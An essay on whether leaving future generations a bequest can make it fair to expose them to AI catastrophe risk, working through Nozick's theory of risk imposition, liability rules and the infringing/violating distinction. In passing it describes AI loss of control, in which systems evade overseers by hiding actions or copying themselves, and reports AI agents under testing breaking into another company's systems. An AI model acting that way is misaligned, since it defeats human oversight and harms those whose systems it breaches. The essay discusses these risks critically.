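# Compensating future people for the risk of an AI catastrophe

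## The risk, the people exposed to it and the meaning of compensation

Compensation for future people is the proposal that a generation can make it fair to expose later generations to a danger by leaving them something of value in return. Here the danger is a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), and the compensation might be capital, knowledge, working institutions or research that makes AI safer. Future people are those born after the decision that exposes them, so they cannot agree to the risk or bargain over it. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing someone to a chance of harm without their consent. Whether compensation can make this fair depends on what the risk is, who bears it and what counts as compensation.

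### Catastrophe and its likelihood

Most of the concern is about loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would have to be able to evade its overseers, for instance by hiding what it does or copying itself elsewhere, and tend to use that ability against their intentions. Someone would also have to deploy it where it could reach critical infrastructure, such as energy grids or financial systems. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that the systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch problems in time.

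In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) count as existential risks both human extinction and a world in which people survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse state. They add that extinction may not immediately follow an AI takeover, because the danger may build up unnoticed or the system may act only after it gains some new capability. Their model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would raise the total risk. Forecasters tend to use a cruder definition. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. This covers both extinction and survivable disasters, which kill many people but leave others alive in a damaged world.

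In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told it "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that such worries did not justify pausing development or building new global controls.

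Some of their colleagues have given figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This was his own view, not the company's. He worries about later models, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he thought the risk from present ones was low. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September, then gave 4% for a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, as Constantin (2026)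 reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He thought the risk of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers went as fast as they could, though he expects them to go slower.

These estimates are subjective opinions, as Christiano himself said of any such number. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is more systematic. Its median expert gave a global AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly (for 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%). But the survey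 closed on June 10, a month before AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Official bodies have mostly declined to give odds. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is about that break-in. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that control will last. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the experimental evidence, reached a conclusion of "weak plausibility" and attributed this to immature testing methods rather than to a low risk.

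The numbers can't sensibly be averaged, since one is for a takeover, another for extinction and a third for the death of a tenth of humanity, each over a different period. So there is no agreed probability from which to calculate a price for the risk. The statements establish only that people who are still building these systems concede a chance of catastrophe and cannot say how large it is.

### Why the exposure runs one way

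People now alive could also be victims of an AI catastrophe, but unlike future people, they can be asked whether they accept the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump a lifting bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Altman, Häggström points out, has asked very few of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake. Häggström doesn't conclude that each of them should have a veto, because that would stop nearly every large project. He looks instead to elections in which an informed public decides about AI risk. Such an election would be hard to arrange but possible, though people who haven't been born yet couldn't vote in it.

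According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, people who live at different times do not cooperate or exchange anything directly. People alive now can set back the interests of remote future people, who cannot affect the well-being of people alive now. This imbalance is permanent, whereas the balance of power between contemporaries can change. As a result, much of what makes ordinary compensation work is missing. A person whose neighbour endangers him can sue, demand payment or threaten to endanger the neighbour in return. Drivers who endanger one another all get to use the roads, so their risks roughly cancel. Remote future people impose no risk on the present generation that could offset the risk it imposes on them.

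Philosophers disagree about whether future people can have rights against the living. On the will theory, a person has a right only if they can waive it or demand that others respect it. Future people can do neither, so on this theory they have no rights against us. On the interest theory, a right protects an important interest, even if its holder can't claim it. Some philosophers have also argued that people who don't exist can't have anything, including rights. The usual reply, which seems right to me, is that future people will have interests and rights when they live, and what we do now can damage these.

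The dispute matters for compensation because a payment normally needs someone to accept it. Nobody can accept on behalf of people born in 2060, so any case for compensating them has to rest on their interests rather than their agreement.

### Four groups of people

A catastrophe would divide future people into four groups, and a payment that suits one may be worthless to another.

Some future people would die in the catastrophe, and the number would depend on when it happened. If extinction came ten years after the decision that caused it, the future people who died would all be children under ten, and most of the dead would be people who were already alive when the decision was made. If it came after sixty years, most of the dead would be future people.

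Others would survive a disaster or be born into the damaged world that follows. They would have lost a great deal, but they would be alive to receive some compensation.

Extinction would also prevent a very large number of people from ever existing. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 potential future humans on Earth. For a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the expected loss is 8,000 lives if only the eight billion people now living count, and 10 billion if potential people count as well. It is contested whether someone who never exists can lose anything, a question related to the non-identity problem (the difficulty of saying that an act harms people who would not have existed without it).

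The last group is the people who live if no catastrophe happens. They were exposed to the risk but not harmed, and they are also best placed to enjoy whatever earlier generations left behind.

### What compensation means

A payment is full compensation if it leaves a person no worse off than he would have been without the act. If a lorry wrecks a car worth £9,000 and its owner spends £600 on hiring another, £9,600 is full compensation and £5,000 is not. The American philosopher Robert Nozick used this standard in his rules for risky acts. Some harms are non-compensable, meaning that no payment to the victim could meet the standard, and death is the clearest example.

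For this subject, it makes sense to read "without the act" as a world in which nobody takes the dangerous step. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, in International Business Times Australia, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as writing that people there believe no one else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". If they are right that a rival would build the same system a few months later, each company can say that its own act leaves future people hardly worse off and that it owes them next to nothing, even though the companies together impose the entire risk.

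People also use "compensation" loosely for four different things. Take a firm that stores explosive chemicals beside a village.

- **Preventing the harm.** The firm moves the tank or fits a better valve. If this removes the danger, there is nothing to compensate.
- **Offsetting the risk.** The firm leaves the tank where it is and rebuilds a deadly road junction, which lowers the risk of death by as much as the tank raised it. If the junction is in another town, the totals balance and the villagers are still in more danger than before.
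- **Paying people for exposure.** Every household gets money for living beside the tank, whether or not it ever explodes.
- **Paying victims afterwards.** The firm waits, and pays those whom an explosion hurts.

Paying people for being exposed to a risk can cost the same as paying them for the harm itself, but the results can be very different. Suppose each of 100 households has a 1% chance of losing a home worth £100,000. Paying every household £1,000 for the exposure costs £100,000. Paying the full value of any home that is lost also costs £100,000 on average. The first scheme treats everyone fairly ex ante, judged by people's prospects before the outcome. Ex post, judged by what finally happens to them, it leaves 99 households £1,000 richer and one £99,000 poorer if a single home is lost.

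Preventing an AI catastrophe would include slowing development and strengthening safeguards. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, so prevention alone has not removed the question of compensation. A developer who pays for safety research might claim it as an offset. A bequest, meaning anything of value deliberately left to future people, is closest to payment for exposure, because it has to be made before anyone knows the outcome. Payment afterwards is possible only if both a payer and a victim still exist. Extinction would remove both, and a survivable disaster could easily remove the payer.

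### A hundred futures, and the Kaldor-Hicks test

In a simple example, a decision to build a powerful AI system could lead to any of 100 equally likely futures. Things go well in 90 of them, 6 bring a survivable disaster and 4 bring extinction. These numbers are made up for illustration. The 10% chance of a bad future happens to match the figure that Hubinger and Hinton mention, but theirs is for extinction alone, which has a 4% chance here. The example also assumes that none of the ten bad futures would occur without the decision.

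Treating the risk as a single draw is another simplification. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a limit like that to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would fall below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

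People who live in the 90 good futures may be much richer because of the decision, and one might argue that their gains outweigh the losses in the other ten. A standard test in economics, the Kaldor-Hicks test, captures part of this argument. It is named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A change passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. For example, a dam that brings a city £50 million and floods farms worth £20 million passes the test even if the farmers get nothing. With actual compensation, the farmers receive their £20 million and the city keeps £30 million.

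Growiec and Prettner's calculation differs from a Kaldor-Hicks test, but it too involves no actual payment. They imagine a benevolent planner who weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction on behalf of humanity as a whole. Even this planner would spend heavily to reduce the risk, and might refuse to build the technology if the risk cannot be eliminated. The conclusion reverses only if the benefit people get from growing wealth has no upper limit. Even when such a calculation favours building, it shows that the gamble is worth taking for people in aggregate without showing whether the losers have received anything.

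The hundred futures also differ from the dam in that the winners can't pay the victims. The city could pay the farmers because they live in the same world, but only one of the hundred futures will happen, so nothing can be transferred from the 90 good futures to the six disasters. Anything meant for the survivors of a disaster has to be in place beforehand, paid for out of what people own before the gains arrive.

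## Nozick on when a risk may be imposed and paid for

A bequest can make a gamble with AI fair only if, under some rule, payment makes a dangerous act permissible. Robert Nozick looked for such a rule in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from him. He was writing about contemporaries, who can sue each other and buy insurance, so each of his arguments needs checking before anyone applies it to people who haven't been born.

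Nozick imagined a world without government in which people hire private agencies to protect their rights. A few people refuse to join and punish offenders themselves, and sooner or later one of them will punish an innocent client of an agency. To decide whether the agency may stop such a person before he has done anything wrong, Nozick had to ask when one person may put another at risk.

### Two questions about boundaries

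Nozick treats each person's rights as a boundary around him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, these rights limit what others may do to a person even if ignoring them would be better for society as a whole. His reason was that the losses and gains fall on different people, since society isn't a single being that takes a loss now and enjoys a gain later. An act that intrudes on what the rights protect is a boundary crossing. Consent removes the objection to it, so a boxer who agrees to a match gives up his right not to be hit on the nose.

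Nozick asked why a society would ever prohibit a boundary crossing without consent if the person responsible compensates the victim. If it never did, anyone who could afford the compensation would be allowed to break a stranger's arm. He also asked why a society would ever permit such a crossing. A society that permitted none would have to punish people even for accidents.

Nozick used "compensation" to mean full compensation. He admitted that he was ignoring some problems with this standard, such as what to do when the victim's position would have worsened the next day anyway. The excuse that a rival would soon have built the same AI system relies on this unresolved problem. Nozick also assumed that the victim takes reasonable precautions, so the agent owes compensation only for what a prudent person would have lost. Future people can take precautions only against dangers they know about,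 so a generation that hid the risk from them could hardly use this assumption to reduce what it owes.

### Why payment may not be enough

Suppose a firm would pay up to £50,000 for the right to test a noisy engine beside a house, and the owner would accept £10,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the firm may go ahead without asking and then pay full compensation, it pays £10,000 and keeps the entire gain of £40,000. Nozick knew of no acceptable theory of the fair price within that range, but he saw no reason why the person who crosses the boundary should always get the best price available. He called the price the two would have agreed on beforehand "market compensation". It is usually more than full compensation, and the best way to discover it is to let them bargain.

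Nozick rejected the view that the market price is due only when someone uses another's property as an input, while full compensation is enough for damage done as a side effect. He reasoned that a place to dump side effects is also a resource with a price. The distinction wouldn't help AI developers either, because even though nobody wants the catastrophe, the developers would still be using other people's safety to make their gains.

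This argument also applies to future people. If the present generation left them full compensation and nothing more, it would keep all the gains for itself. Nobody can discover the price that would divide the gains fairly, because the two sides can't bargain, and Nozick thought any other way of finding it would be "highly inaccurate". So full compensation is the minimum, and the chapter doesn't establish how much more would be fair. This may not matter much if AI goes well, since future people would then share in its gains without anyone having to pay them.

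Nozick's argument from fear is more original. Someone who hears that a man got $2,000 in damages after slipping outside a house and breaking his arm might think the man lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I might break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000," he would spend the month afraid. The stranger could compensate him for the fear too, but a system that allows such attacks also frightens many people who are never attacked, and nobody compensates them. Almost nobody could afford to compensate everyone he frightened. Other boundary crossings don't cause this fear even when people know they may happen, such as someone taking their car and paying for all the inconvenience.

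How much of this applies to future people depends on what they know. Those born while the danger persists may well fear it, and an inheritance wouldn't stop that, because, as Nozick noticed, people fear one part of a package even when they would welcome the whole. But he also wondered whether people who grow up among frequent, random dangers might get used to them, in which case fear would not be a deep reason for prohibition. People born into a world with dangerous AI would be in about that position. And people don't fear a risk they never hear about, so if fear were the main objection, secrecy would be an easy remedy. Nozick considered a similar scheme, in which victims are bribed to keep quiet, and answered that people who knew they lived under it would be uneasy about what they weren't hearing. That is a fair answer, but it shows that fear alone can't justify prohibiting the risk for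 the sake of people who come later.

Nozick's most important argument here takes only a few lines, after which he sets the issue aside. If no payment could compensate for an injury, then a rule that permits the act only if the victim is compensated in effect forbids it. The argument applies fully to future people who would die in a catastrophe. It applies less to people who survive one, since a payment could make up for at least some of their losses, and not at all to people who are put at risk but not harmed.

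Nozick added that a system that lets people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation uses people as means and can upset their plans arbitrarily, and that the person who crosses a boundary may not know whether he will be able to pay. Future people have no plans yet to upset, but once alive they could still complain that earlier people had gambled with their lives for profit.

Nozick also worked out when a duty to pay would fail to deter. Let G be the agent's gain from the act and p the chance that the authorities catch him. If they do, he pays compensation C, goes through the distress of a trial D, and pays the expenses of the investigation E. He has little reason to hold back if

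p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G.

Someone who stands to gain £10 million, with a one-in-five chance of capture and costs of £30 million if caught, compares an expected cost of £6 million with an expected gain of £8 million and goes ahead. If the harm comes sixty years later, the chance of capture is close to zero for most of the people deciding today, so no later payment, however large, would make them hesitate.

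### Why consent can't always be required

Nozick begins his case for permission with victims whose agreement the agent can't easily get in advance. The agent may know who the victim will be but be unable to reach him, or know that the act will harm someone but be unable to find out whom. In other cases the agent could ask, but only at absurd expense, as when the victim is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. A flat ban would rule out acts that do a great deal of good and, in Nozick's phrase, can pay their way. He thought the most efficient policy would allow an unfeared act whenever reaching agreement in advance costs more than compensating afterwards.

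Nozick didn't think efficiency was enough. It would permit boundary crossings for very small benefits, and the arguments about fear, fair division and the use of people as means would still apply. Permitting only acts whose benefits are "great enough" doesn't help much unless society has some way to decide which acts qualify. Nozick admitted that he had found no precise principle here.

Nozick's argument about cases where consent can't be obtained carries over to future people more easily than his others, because nobody can ask them at any price. But even in those cases, he wanted people not to fear the act, the benefits to be large, and compensation to be paid. The last condition sets him apart from the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. In his remarks on pollution, he wrote that if a society allows a noisy airport because the benefits outweigh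 the costs, the people who benefit should actually compensate the neighbours.

It also matters why consent is impossible. The monk comes out after six months, so anyone whose business with him can wait should wait. Putting off a decision for twenty-five years would let some people who are now unborn take part in it, though there would always be others still to come. Nozick also excluded cases where consent is missing simply because the victim refuses. A company that suspects future people would refuse can't use their absence to get around that refusal.

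Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, says that virtually every natural-rights theorist makes some exception for cases where consent is impossible, though he is somewhat sceptical of the exception himself. His examples are an unconscious airline passenger whom a doctor treats, and future children, who can't agree to being born. The passenger is the easy case because the doctor acts only for his sake. Exposing future people to the risk of a catastrophe is partly for their sake and partly, perhaps mostly, for the sake of people alive now, so presuming their consent requires some evidence that the gamble is good for them.

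Nozick does mention future people in a footnote to the chapter, in a discussion of conservation. He suggests that if they will pay to visit unspoiled forests, it is in someone's interest to preserve the forests. Markets can't protect people from AI in the same way because, unlike the owner of a forest, a developer who decides not to build a dangerous system has nothing to sell to people in 2090.

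### Trains, Russian roulette and the missing line

The discussion so far has assumed that a boundary crossing is certain or nearly certain. Risky acts are harder for a theory of rights to handle because any of them might harm someone, though most never do.

Nozick compared running trains with playing Russian roulette on a passer-by without his agreement. If the revolver has one bullet and enough chambers, say a million, a stranger who points it at someone beside a railway line and pulls the trigger may impose no more risk than the passing train does. Society still forbids the game and allows the train, so the probability of harm can't be what separates them. The difference is that society thinks trains are worth the risk and the game isn't.

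Someone has to judge which activities are valuable enough to allow despite their risks, and in Nozick's world without government nobody has the right to make that judgment for everyone. The problem gets worse when risks add up. Many acts may each be too safe to worry anyone but dangerous together, and if different people perform them, no single person is responsible for the total. Suppose five AI companies each impose an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. Each might stay within a 2% limit, but the combined risk is about 4.9%. Nozick thought it would be needlessly strict to ban every act in such a set, but he had no procedure for choosing which to allow. No authority today can make that choice for every AI developer.

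Nozick explained why the natural-rights tradition can't comfortably set a threshold of expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) below which risks are permissible. The tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, so it has no minimum for harms that are certain. A matching threshold for risks would be absurdly low. If we value a life at £1 million for illustration, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing someone has an expected harm of one penny, so much of ordinary life would violate somebody's rights. Any higher threshold looks arbitrary. Nozick allowed that a better theory might sort risky acts by something other than probability, but he knew of no satisfactory one.

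This uncertainty is of limited help to AI developers, because a theory can be vague about where the line falls and still be clear about cases far above it. A 1% chance of killing someone is a million times the risk in the penny example.

### Prohibit, pay the injured or pay the exposed

Without a line, Nozick listed three ways of treating an act that might cross someone's boundary:

- **Prohibit it.** The law punishes the act even if the agent pays for any harm, and even if no harm results.
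- **Pay the injured.** The act is permitted if the agent compensates those whose boundaries it actually crosses.
- **Pay the exposed.** The act is permitted if the agent compensates everyone who runs the risk, whatever happens to them.

Paying only the injured is much cheaper to administer than paying everyone exposed. Nozick thought paying everyone exposed makes sense if imposing a risk is already a boundary crossing, perhaps because people know about the risk and fear it. He also pointed out that the exposed could pool their payments to compensate the injured fully. In the earlier example, the 100 households' payments would together be enough to rebuild the one home that is lost.

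Pooling works because the owners of the 99 homes still standing can cover the loss. In an AI catastrophe, most people would suffer losses at the same time, so there might be few or no unharmed members left to compensate the rest.

Joshua Rabinowitz's thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978) has the closest reading of these three rules. In the section on the risk of death, he notices that a rule of paying people for being exposed to a risk gives them no right to refuse it. Someone who dislikes the offer can only leave the area at his own expense. Nozick had compared these payments to the higher wages for dangerous jobs, but a worker bargains over his wage and would probably insist on injury compensation as well. So Rabinowitz proposes a fourth rule, under which the agent pays everyone exposed, and pays those who are injured again for the harm. He thinks this rule is plainly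 fairer and suspects that it is what Nozick had in mind.

The fourth rule risks paying twice. Applied to the 100 households at full rates, it costs £200,000 against an expected loss of £100,000. A sensible version would reduce the payment for exposure so that it covers only the fear and whatever the later payment leaves out. The rule is still an improvement for future people, because those who live through a disaster have lost far more than those who were only at risk, and an equal inheritance for everyone would ignore this. For people who die, it adds nothing to a rule of paying the exposed, because they can't be paid again. Future people also can't avoid the risk by leaving the area.

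### Fried's pool of risks

Nozick also discussed the philosopher Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death. Under this agreement, each person gains the right to endanger others in pursuit of his own ends and grants them the same right in return. If the risks are reciprocal, as they roughly are among drivers, no one is especially badly off and no one has to pay.

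Nozick thought that explicit payment for each risk would be fairer, since some people impose more risk than they bear. But measuring every risk and collecting every payment would be enormously expensive, even with central records and occasional net settlements, so a society might have to fall back on Fried's pool. He then raised an objection that matters a great deal here, which is that a child who dies from one of these risks has never had a benefit comparable to that of the adults who imposed it. Nozick considered the reply that every adult once faced the same risks as a child, and that every child who grows up will be able to impose them on others, but he said this doesn't significantly improve matters.

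Future people are in the position of that child, because they bear risks from us and cannot impose any on us. Nozick's answer works just as well against a possible argument that generations form a chain, in which each endangers the next and accepts the danger from the one before. The right to endanger one's own successors is no use to a person who dies before using it. Extinction also breaks the chain, since the last generation has no successors.

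Rabinowitz describes a man who makes the same complaint from the other side. The man is meticulous about never endangering anyone and thinks it unfair that others may endanger him at all. Rabinowitz finds no argument in Nozick that should convince him. One might suspect that nobody is this careful towards their contemporaries, but nobody endangers people who died before they were born.

Rabinowitz's preferred solution starts from the fact that people normally both create risks and bear them. He wants public rules about risk, perhaps made democratically, to replace separate dealings between two people. That is a reasonable way to regulate traffic, but it does little for future people, who take no part in either the exchange of risks or the vote.

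### Paying for death before it happens

Nozick doubted that death can be compensated, but he didn't rule out payment where lives are at risk. He wrote that if death can't be compensated, the "next best alternative" might be to compensate everyone who runs the risk. A payment after death comes too late for the victim, but he can use one made while he is alive. Nozick didn't claim that this amounts to full compensation, since someone who takes the money and dies is still worse off than if there had been no risk.

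He also saw how a payment due after death could benefit the victim beforehand. Suppose the law awards £2 million to the estate of anyone killed by a certain activity, which has a one in 1,000 chance of killing each person nearby. Each of them could sell the right to the award to a company that buys up many such rights. The company would pay somewhat less than £2,000, the expected value of the award, to allow for interest and its profit. Everyone exposed to the risk could therefore be paid, and those who came to no harm would keep their money. Those who died would not be fully compensated, but Nozick thought that each person might still find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory ex ante.

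The scheme fails if humanity goes extinct, because no company would buy a right that nobody could ever collect on. It would do little better in a survivable disaster, because awards to every estate would fall due at once and few payers could cover them. Small children could not sell anything without a guardian.

The "next best alternative" is still available because it doesn't depend on the sale of rights. A bequest can reach people before a catastrophe without any company buying their claims. How much it helps them depends on how long they live. If extinction comes ten years after the decision, a child born in the fifth year will have had five years' use of the bequest, so it would have to be something that makes a difference to a child that young.

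### What the critics object to

Several critics think theories like Nozick's can't cope with risk at all. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that Lockean natural-rights theories, usually associated with laissez-faire, have different implications when applied to pollution. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives a case in which some trivial pollution settles on a person's skin and carries a small risk of mild irritation. If his right over his own body is absolute, the polluter needs his permission, and no one may light a fire without the agreement of everybody the smoke might affect.

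The best reply is that people have stronger protection against some intrusions than others, so slight risks of slight harms can be imposed without consent but grave ones can't. This makes the theory less simple, which may be why Nozick was reluctant to grade rights in this way. But it only helps with cases like the bonfire, because anyone who grades rights by seriousness will protect people against a risk of extinction as strongly as against anything.

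McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thinks that Nozick's own argument about risk can be answered, but that the rights view fails for a deeper reason. The view tests each act against the claims of individuals, so it can permit a way of disposing of chemical waste that spreads the risk over many farmers, even though it would forbid the same method if one person owned all the farms. McKerlie finds the method objectionable whoever owns the land. He adds that inventing a right against risk doesn't help, because somebody would still have to decide how much risk violates it.

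This problem is less serious for AI than for chemical waste, because a catastrophe that kills everyone doesn't divide the risk into small shares. If 4 futures in 100 end in extinction, each person alive at the time faced the full 4% risk, so a test applied to one individual at a time will still find a large risk. A case like the five companies does cause trouble, because different agents each stay under the limit while the person exposed bears the total risk. McKerlie also mentions such "conspiracies" and thinks it is easier to argue that they infringe rights.

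Warren criticises Nozick from the opposite direction. He thinks rights are close to absolute, and that Nozick conceded too much by letting people act against others because of risk and fear. He quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who wrote that once force is allowed against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". In Warren's view, force may be used to stop an armed robber coming through the door, who has begun an aggressive action, but not a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. One could defend Nozick by saying that all self-defence responds to probabilities, since even a robber's gun may not be loaded. Warren replies that the two cases still differ in kind.

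But Warren admits in a footnote that this idea doesn't obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". That is a serious gap, and it includes AI development, since training a powerful system isn't an attack on anyone. If only aggression could justify stopping people, the rest of the world would have to let AI developers go ahead. Nozick's looser rule looks better for that reason.

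Part of this dispute concerns Nozick's "principle of compensation", which covers people who are forbidden to take risks rather than people exposed to them. Under it, those who gain security from a ban must make up for the disadvantage it causes. An epileptic who may not drive has to hire taxis, so the people made safer should help pay for them. A manufacturer who may not use an efficient but dangerous process gets nothing if he can earn his living another way, because losing one's most profitable option is not a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. An AI company that had to give up one hazardous line of work would resemble the manufacturer much more than the epileptic, so under Nozick's principle a government that prohibited the work would probably owe it nothing.

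Some of the objections apply to both payments. Warren complains that Nozick needs a just price that doesn't come from any market, and that he counts an offer as adequate even when the person refuses it. Nozick could answer that full compensation isn't a market price, since it depends on how well off the victim would have been without the act. This answer works for a wrecked car, but it is much weaker for people whose tastes and circumstances nobody knows, and who may decide in fifty years that what they inherited wasn't enough.

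According to an older objection, people either have a right to do something and needn't pay for it, or have no such right and should stop. Nozick considered this argument in connection with bans on risky acts and called it too short, because a person might have a right to do something only if he pays. The lawyer Randy Barnett, whom Warren quotes, wouldn't accept this. He holds that a purchase price makes an exchange permissible, but that compensation never makes an aggression permissible, because only the holder of a right can give it up. The philosopher Eric Mack replies that Barnett is assuming what he has to prove, since the question is whether the compensated act violates a right at all.

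Mack's reply is logically correct, and it is consistent with a right to expose future people to risk on condition of paying them. But that condition would be demanding, because it would have to be met for each person exposed, including the child who dies at five. A large inheritance for the survivors wouldn't count towards what that child was due.

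## Whether a benefit can cancel the wrong of risking a death

Paying someone after harming him can make up for his loss, but it may not remove the wrong. A thief who returns a bicycle after a week and pays for the rental of another has compensated the owner, but he still shouldn't have taken it. If the same is true of imposing risks, a generation could leave its successors a fortune and still have treated them unjustly.

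Two cases help test these arguments. In both, a company builds a machine, and a year later a girl called Mira is born, who would have been born without the machine too. In the certain case, the machine will kill her on her twentieth birthday. In the low-risk case, it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her that day. In both cases, the company gives her a large sum when she is ten. The hundred futures fall between these cases, since 4 of them end in extinction, but a 4% chance of death is 40,000 times Mira's risk in the low-risk case.

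### Rules that let people act first and pay later

The best argument that payment can remove the wrong comes from law. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) compared the ways the law can protect an entitlement, meaning an interest that the state favours when people's interests conflict. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it without asking if he pays a value set by the state, even if the holder says he would have demanded more. Some entitlements are inalienable, so their holders can't sell them at all, as when the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery.

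"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" uses a park as its main example. A thousand people each own a plot that is worth $8,000 to them, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park. The town would gain $10 million and the owners would lose $8 million, so a sale could benefit everyone. But if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, the sale fails. Under a liability rule, the state can take the land and pay the owners a price it sets. Similarly, if people had a property right not to be injured, every driver would have to find everyone he might hit and buy the right to injure them, and many worthwhile activities would stop.

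Bargaining with future people is impossible, not just expensive, so the argument for a liability rule looks even stronger for them. The rule also gives them more than the Kaldor-Hicks test, which is in substance Calabresi and Melamed's definition of efficiency, because under a liability rule the money actually reaches the loser. *Rethinking Legal Rights*, a 1986 law review article, describes the result as a duplicate of a market exchange's. A defender of payment can then argue that where a liability rule applies, a person's right is only a right to be paid, and that nobody wrongs him if he is paid.

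A benefit could plausibly cancel the wrong when the risk of death is low, since a public body could put a rough price on the danger and make the company pay it. This isn't plausible when death is certain, because no decent legal system would let a company kill a child for a fee. Calabresi and Melamed saw a similar problem even with theft. If a thief only had to pay for what he took, every property rule would become a liability rule, and they explained criminal penalties partly as a way to prevent this.

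A liability rule also depends on someone being able to set a value. Calabresi and Melamed admit that the state may get the value wrong even for land, because an owner who wants $12,000 for a $10,000 plot may be bluffing or may be attached to the place. They add that when a sale to a polluter would injure so many neighbours that no buyer would cover the cost, forbidding the sale is more efficient than setting up a system to price the harm. An act that endangers everybody's life is an obvious candidate for prohibition too.

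The Kaldor-Hicks test gives odd results here. If no sum could compensate Mira for a certain death, the machine fails the test because the winners couldn't compensate her. If she would accept a modest sum for a one-in-a-million risk of death, the machine can pass, even if she never gets the money.

In *Property Rights, Future Generations and the Destruction and Degradation of Natural Resources*, the philosopher Dan Dennis (2014) argues for compensating future people. He reasons that nobody made the earth's resources, so no generation deserves a larger share because it came first. He borrows an example of sailors shipwrecked on an uninhabited island. They could all agree only on an equal division, and a woman who washed ashore two days before the others couldn't claim a quarter of the island by fencing it off. In the same way, someone who burns oil today uses up part of what later people are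 entitled to. That person avoids wronging them if he pays for measures that limit the damage and also leaves goods, such as medical advances or useful buildings, that will help them live good lives as much as the oil would have.

On this view, we owe future people a fair share of useful things, and one useful thing can replace another. Compensation therefore removes the wrong, and for oil this may well be correct. Dennis counts inadequately tested technology and experiments that go wrong among the ways of damaging what future people inherit, so his rule would cover an AI disaster that ruined farmland. But his argument for equal shares works only for things that belong to nobody in particular. Mira's life is not one of those things, so his argument doesn't show that medical advances could make up for ending it or risking it.

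### Infringing a right and violating it

The standard example in this debate comes from Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a locked cabin, breaks a window, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm until the storm passes. Nearly everyone agrees that he may do this and that he owes the owner for the damage. The debt is hard to explain if the owner's right lapsed during the storm, because the hiker would then have been free to take what he took.

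Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, distinguished infringing a right from violating it in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977). A person infringes a right by doing what it rules out, and violates it only if doing so is also wrong. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is in a locked box on the porch of someone who is out of town. Breaking the box open infringes the owner's right without violating it.

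On this account, people pay because they have infringed a right, and the emergency makes the infringement permissible. Someone who broke into the same cabin for a free holiday would violate the owner's rights even if he left twice the price of the furniture on the table. This seriously undermines the idea that a bequest could make a dangerous act permissible, because a debt that arises from a justified act can't be what justified it.

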